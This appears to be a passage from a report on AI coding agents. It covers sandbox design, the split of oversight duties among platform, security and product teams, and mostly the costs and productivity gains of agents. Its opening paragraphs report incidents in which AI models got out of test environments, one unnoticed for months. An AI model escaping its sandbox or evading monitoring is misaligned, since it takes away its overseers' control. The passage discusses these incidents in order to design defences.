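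Waltz and Mogull differ mainly over where the sandbox ends. For a team that has to build one, it is more useful to count every service the agent can reach as part of the sandbox, and by that definition the sandbox had a hole. But testing didn't find the hole, which is also a reason not to rely on isolation alone. Gadi Evron, who also works with the Cloud Security Alliance, goes further in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*. He wants controls inside agents that watch their actions and decisions, "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing".

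Other companies' experience supports parts of both positions. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot also got out of test environments, in several cases through an unintended internet connection or a configuration error. Better-built environments would have prevented those cases. But one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, so monitoring was also missing there. Evron's proposal adds a useful layer, but it can't replace controls outside the agent, because a control inside the agent may fail when the agent does.

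### Who builds, watches and decides

In its post-mortem of the incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends that other companies make a named person responsible for responding when an AI system behaves unexpectedly. In most companies, that person will need help from the security team, the platform team (which maintains the tools and servers other engineers use), and the product team (whose developers give the agent its work).

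| Team | Builds and maintains | Watches | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Sandboxes, proxies, log collection and the means to restore files | Blocked work, missing logs and agents running outside a sandbox | How to change a boundary that blocks legitimate work |
| Security | Limits that developers can't override, alert rules and definitions of an incident | Credential use, attempts to pass a boundary and patterns across sessions | Whether to stop an agent during a serious alert |
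| Product | The agent's task and the project's list of network destinations | Whether the agent's actions match the request | Whether to accept its changes |

Some decisions need two teams. A developer who wants to add a network destination should propose it in the project's file, and someone from security should approve any address that could receive company data. The platform team can approve ordinary package sites alone. When an alert concerns an agent's use of a password, security investigates, but the agent's owner has to be available to say whether the task required it.

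Responders should have the authority to stop an agent without first finding its owner or proving that it has done harm. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Other companies could adopt the same rule with a shorter limit for agents that can change live systems, since an agent can do a lot in half an hour. The product team will usually want its work to continue, so security should also have to agree before the agent restarts.

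## Do the gains exceed the cost of checking?

Agents probably save most engineering teams more time than they take up, but the margin seems small enough that a few extra hours of checking or one expensive outage could cancel it. Much of the evidence on these losses comes from companies that sell ways to reduce them, and the best experiments tested tools that are now outdated.

### An account for a team of ten

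A team can work out what agents are worth to it as follows:

net gain = value of time saved − extra review and debugging − model spending − controls − expected cost of incidents

Suppose ten engineers at the photograph company each work 40 hours a week, 44 weeks a year. Each costs $176,000 a year, the figure in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). The other assumptions are invented. An hour of an engineer's time then costs $100, and one hour a week from all ten costs $44,000 a year.

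| Item | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 8 hours per person a week | $352,000 |
| Extra review and debugging | 4 hours per person a week | −$176,000 |
| AI models | $6,000 per person | −$60,000 |
| Controls, such as sandboxes, logs and drills | A quarter of one engineer's time | −$44,000 |
| Extra incidents | 2 a year at $20,000 each | −$40,000 |
| **Net gain** | | **$32,000** |

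The gain disappears if agents cause 3.6 extra incidents a year instead of two, or if checking takes 4.7 hours per person a week instead of four.

In the account, a saved hour is worth what the engineer costs. That overstates its value if the hour goes into an extra meeting, and understates it if the hour produces a feature that attracts many customers. Each engineer in the example has four spare hours a week after checking, and the team loses money if it wastes more than 18% of them.

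The cost of an outage matters even more. DORA's example assumes that an outage lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, or $400,000 in total. At that cost, the team would lose money if agents caused more than one extra outage every five or six years.

A team can use the same figures to decide how much to check. Another hour of checking per person each week costs $44,000 a year. If incidents cost $20,000 each, the extra checking has to prevent more than two a year to be worthwhile. If they cost $400,000 each, preventing one every nine years is enough. A team should therefore concentrate its checking on the systems where failures cost most.

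### Time and incidents in surveys

Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the research firm Coleman Parkes to survey 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026 (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the leaders' engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Seventy-nine percent of the leaders said releases were no faster than before AI.

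These figures are managers' estimates, and the comparison doesn't show how long debugging took before AI. If engineers used to spend 17 hours debugging and 20 writing code, and agents halved the writing time, debugging would now take longer than writing code even though it had not increased. The companies also build mission-critical software on complex code, so their debugging is probably slower than average.

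The survey also found that 81% of leaders had seen a production incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. Large companies release a lot of software, so even a low rate of incidents per release could produce this figure. If every company had the same incident rate and incidents happened at random, 81% would correspond to an average of about 1.7 incidents per company in six months. The true average could be much higher if a few companies have most of the incidents, but the survey can't show this because it asked only whether there had been at least one.

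Other sellers' surveys have the same weakness. In the New Relic survey that Faros cites, 82% of leaders reported a production failure tied to AI code in six months (Express Computer, *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*). New Relic sells monitoring software. Qodo, which sells code review, reports in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* that a quarter of organisations had suffered a complete outage that respondents attributed directly to AI code. Lightrun (2026), which sells tools for investigating live systems, reports that developers spend 38% of their week on debugging, verification and troubleshooting. That is close to Undo's figure, but it also lacks a comparison with the time before AI.

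Atlassian, which sells planning software and coding agents, reported that the share of developers who say AI saves them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*. About half now spend at least four hours a week managing AI output. Even so, 87% said AI helps them write code faster.

The fall probably has more to do with the survey than with the tools. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025 but only 1,560 in 2026, according to IT Masters Mag, so the two groups may differ. The survey's results have also swung before. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that the share of developers who saved any time with AI rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025.

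The 2025 result is also hard to reconcile with figures from DX, a measurement company that Atlassian owns. If 68% of developers saved at least ten hours, the average saving was at least 6.8 hours. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives an average of 3.9 hours for early 2026 and reports that savings had been rising since mid-2025. Atlassian's 2026 result fits that average, so its 2025 result was probably too high.

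DX's 3.9 hours is close to the four hours left after checking in the example above. But developers estimated that figure themselves, and it is unclear whether they subtracted the time they spent checking. If they didn't, the example is too optimistic.

Some of the extra output may also come from longer working days, which a company would overlook if it counted only releases. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers released more software but worked longer hours. By contrast, 80% of developers told Atlassian they could deliver more without extra hours.

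### What the experiments found

The early randomised experiments tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested lines of code. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, developers with Copilot were 55.8% more productive at building a small web server. The other combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with Copilot. The gains varied by company. Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

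METR tested AI tools on real work in early 2025. Experienced developers chose tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the developers still believed AI had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust the hours people report saving.

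In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, which eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results separately for two groups:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

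Both intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers ran agents in the background while doing other work, so it was hard to record how long a task took.

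*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference supports METR's suspicion that the tasks missing from the experiment were ones where AI helps most.

The 19% slowdown was measured with older tools, so it is no longer a good reason to expect agents to slow developers down. METR itself thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since. The size of the gain is uncertain. O'Reilly reports that 349 technical workers whom METR surveyed in May 2026 estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but these estimates are also self-reported.

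*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared changes over time in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with changes in similar projects that didn't. Adopters added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Code complexity rose by 41.6% and warnings from automated quality checks by 30.3%, and both increases lasted.

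More recent results on code quality are better. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests by five coding agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Projects reverted Codex's changes half as often as people's, but Devin's 1.3 times as often.

Both results can be true. If agents' code needs as much maintenance per line as people's, but a project adds 28.6% more lines, the new code needs 28.6% more maintenance in total. The company gains only if the extra code is worth the extra maintenance.

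These studies are hard to combine into a single estimate. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, though a typical study used only five. It concludes that the tools can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### DORA's estimate of the return

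DORA expects productivity to fall when a company first adopts AI and to rise later, a pattern it calls a J-curve. Engineers first have to learn the tools, check unfamiliar output, and adapt their tests and release process to a larger volume of code. DORA's sample calculation assumes a 15% drop for three months, but DORA didn't measure the drop and acknowledges that nobody can predict how deep or long it will be. For the ten engineers at the photograph company, the same drop would cost $66,000, or about two years of their net gain.

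The sample company has 500 technical staff. DORA adds up these costs and benefits for the first year:

- **Costs:** $5.1 million for training, AI tools and infrastructure, and $3.3 million for the drop in productivity
- **Benefits:** $11 million from avoided hiring and almost $1 million from extra features, minus $344,000 for additional downtime

The downtime figure assumes that the company's releases rise from 50 to 56 a year and their failure rate from 5% to 6%. The result is a return of 39% and payback in about eight months.

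DORA warns that these estimates are highly uncertain and meant to start a discussion. DORA is owned by Google, which sells AI tools. The next table changes one assumption at a time in DORA's calculation.

| Change | First-year return |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| No revenue from extra features | 27% |
| Each person saves 3.9 hours a week, as in DX's data, instead of 5 | 10% |
| AI tools cost $6,000 per person a year instead of $330 | 4% |
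| The drop in productivity lasts six months instead of three | About 0% |

DORA's calculation also counts some time twice, because it treats the same saved hour as both avoiding hiring and producing features. It doesn't include the cost of checking as a separate item after the initial drop, although fewer releases would partly reflect it. For complex older code, DORA cites research that puts the productivity gain at 10% or less, which is below the 12.5% net time saving it assumes for its sample company.

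The $330 for AI tools is probably far too low for a team that uses agents heavily. DX found that the median organisation's spending on AI rose from about $1,500 a quarter in mid-2025 to nearly $44,000 a quarter in mid-2026. In a company with 100 developers, $44,000 a quarter would come to $1,760 a year per developer. DX also found that smaller companies pay more per developer than large ones.

DORA says the price of using models is approaching zero, citing a 280-fold fall between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies can still spend more because they use models much more. Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026) reports that only 45% of leaders called their AI spending highly predictable from one quarter to the next.

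### Why checking becomes more valuable

Writing a change and checking it are what economists call complements, because a company needs both before it can safely release the change. When one becomes easy, the other limits output and gains value.

Suppose a change is worth $600 to the photograph company and takes four hours to write and one to check. At $100 an hour, writing costs $400, so the company could pay up to $200 for the hour of checking and break even. If an agent writes the change for $10, the company could pay up to $590 for the same hour. An extra hour of checking is then worth almost three times as much, as long as enough changes worth $600 are waiting.

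The share of time developers spend coding limits how much a team can gain from faster coding alone. That share is 16%, according to Atlassian research reported in SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). If agents reduced it to zero and everything else took as long as before, the same people could finish at most 1 / (1 − 0.16) = 1.19 times as much work, a gain of 19%. Extra checking would use up some of that gain.

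One objection is that the extra changes may be worth less than the earlier ones, since a company usually does its most valuable work first. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper, cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who followed AI-assisted work from code to release and found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. If the next change is worth less than $110, the photograph company shouldn't make it, and hiring more reviewers won't help.

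Checking may also take less work as AI reviewers and automated tests improve. But some faults are obvious only to people who know the subject. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and spotted an invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. Teams may therefore be shorter on knowledge of what the software should do than on time to read code. A company can't quickly acquire that knowledge, because much of it comes from years of work on the same system.

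### Senior engineers, juniors and security staff

Agents may help some engineers while giving others more work. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that in the experiments with 4,867 developers, the gains went mostly to juniors, while seniors who knew the code well gained little or nothing. In New Relic's survey, 86% of leaders said senior staff were spending more time fixing code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that some operations engineers spend up to a third of their week on this.

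In the ten-person example, the team spends 40 hours a week on extra checking. If three senior engineers did all of it, they would spend a third of their time on it. Requiring a senior's sign-off, as Amazon reportedly did for AI-assisted changes, concentrates the checking on senior engineers.

If the senior engineers get tired of checking and leave, the cost could easily exceed the gain. DORA estimates that replacing a developer costs 1.5 to 2 times their salary, which here is at least $264,000, or more than eight years of the team's net gain. DORA leaves staff turnover out of its calculation because the effect varies so much.

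Agents can give companies a reason to hire juniors by making them more productive, but they can also do many of the simple tasks juniors used to learn from, which makes hiring them less necessary. Companies also have a reason to leave training to others, because a junior they train may later work for another company. In LeadDev's *The engineering leadership report 2026* (2026), 84% of engineering leaders expect AI to make it harder for junior developers to enter the profession and grow in it.

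Reported hiring has changed less than engineers' expectations suggest. Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents reliably, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 56.7% expected juniors to have a harder time finding jobs and 45.5% expected the same for seniors, but only 26.4% of companies were reportedly slowing or stopping hiring. These figures come from survey answers rather than payroll data, and they don't show whether AI caused the slowdown or which jobs disappeared.

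A team can protect some training time by having one senior and one junior review an agent's change together for an hour a week, which costs a modest $8,800 a year. The junior could write down the faults they see before the senior comments, so the team can tell whether the junior's judgment is improving.

None of these surveys measures the effect on security jobs, but the security workload depends partly on how many agents a company runs. The median respondent in Temporal's survey ran five agents, so a team of ten would run 50 at that rate. If each agent set off one alert a week and each alert took 15 minutes to investigate, security staff would spend 12.5 hours a week on this team's alerts. At $100 an hour, that is $55,000 a year, more than the example's whole budget for controls. Agent logs can shorten many of these investigations, though.
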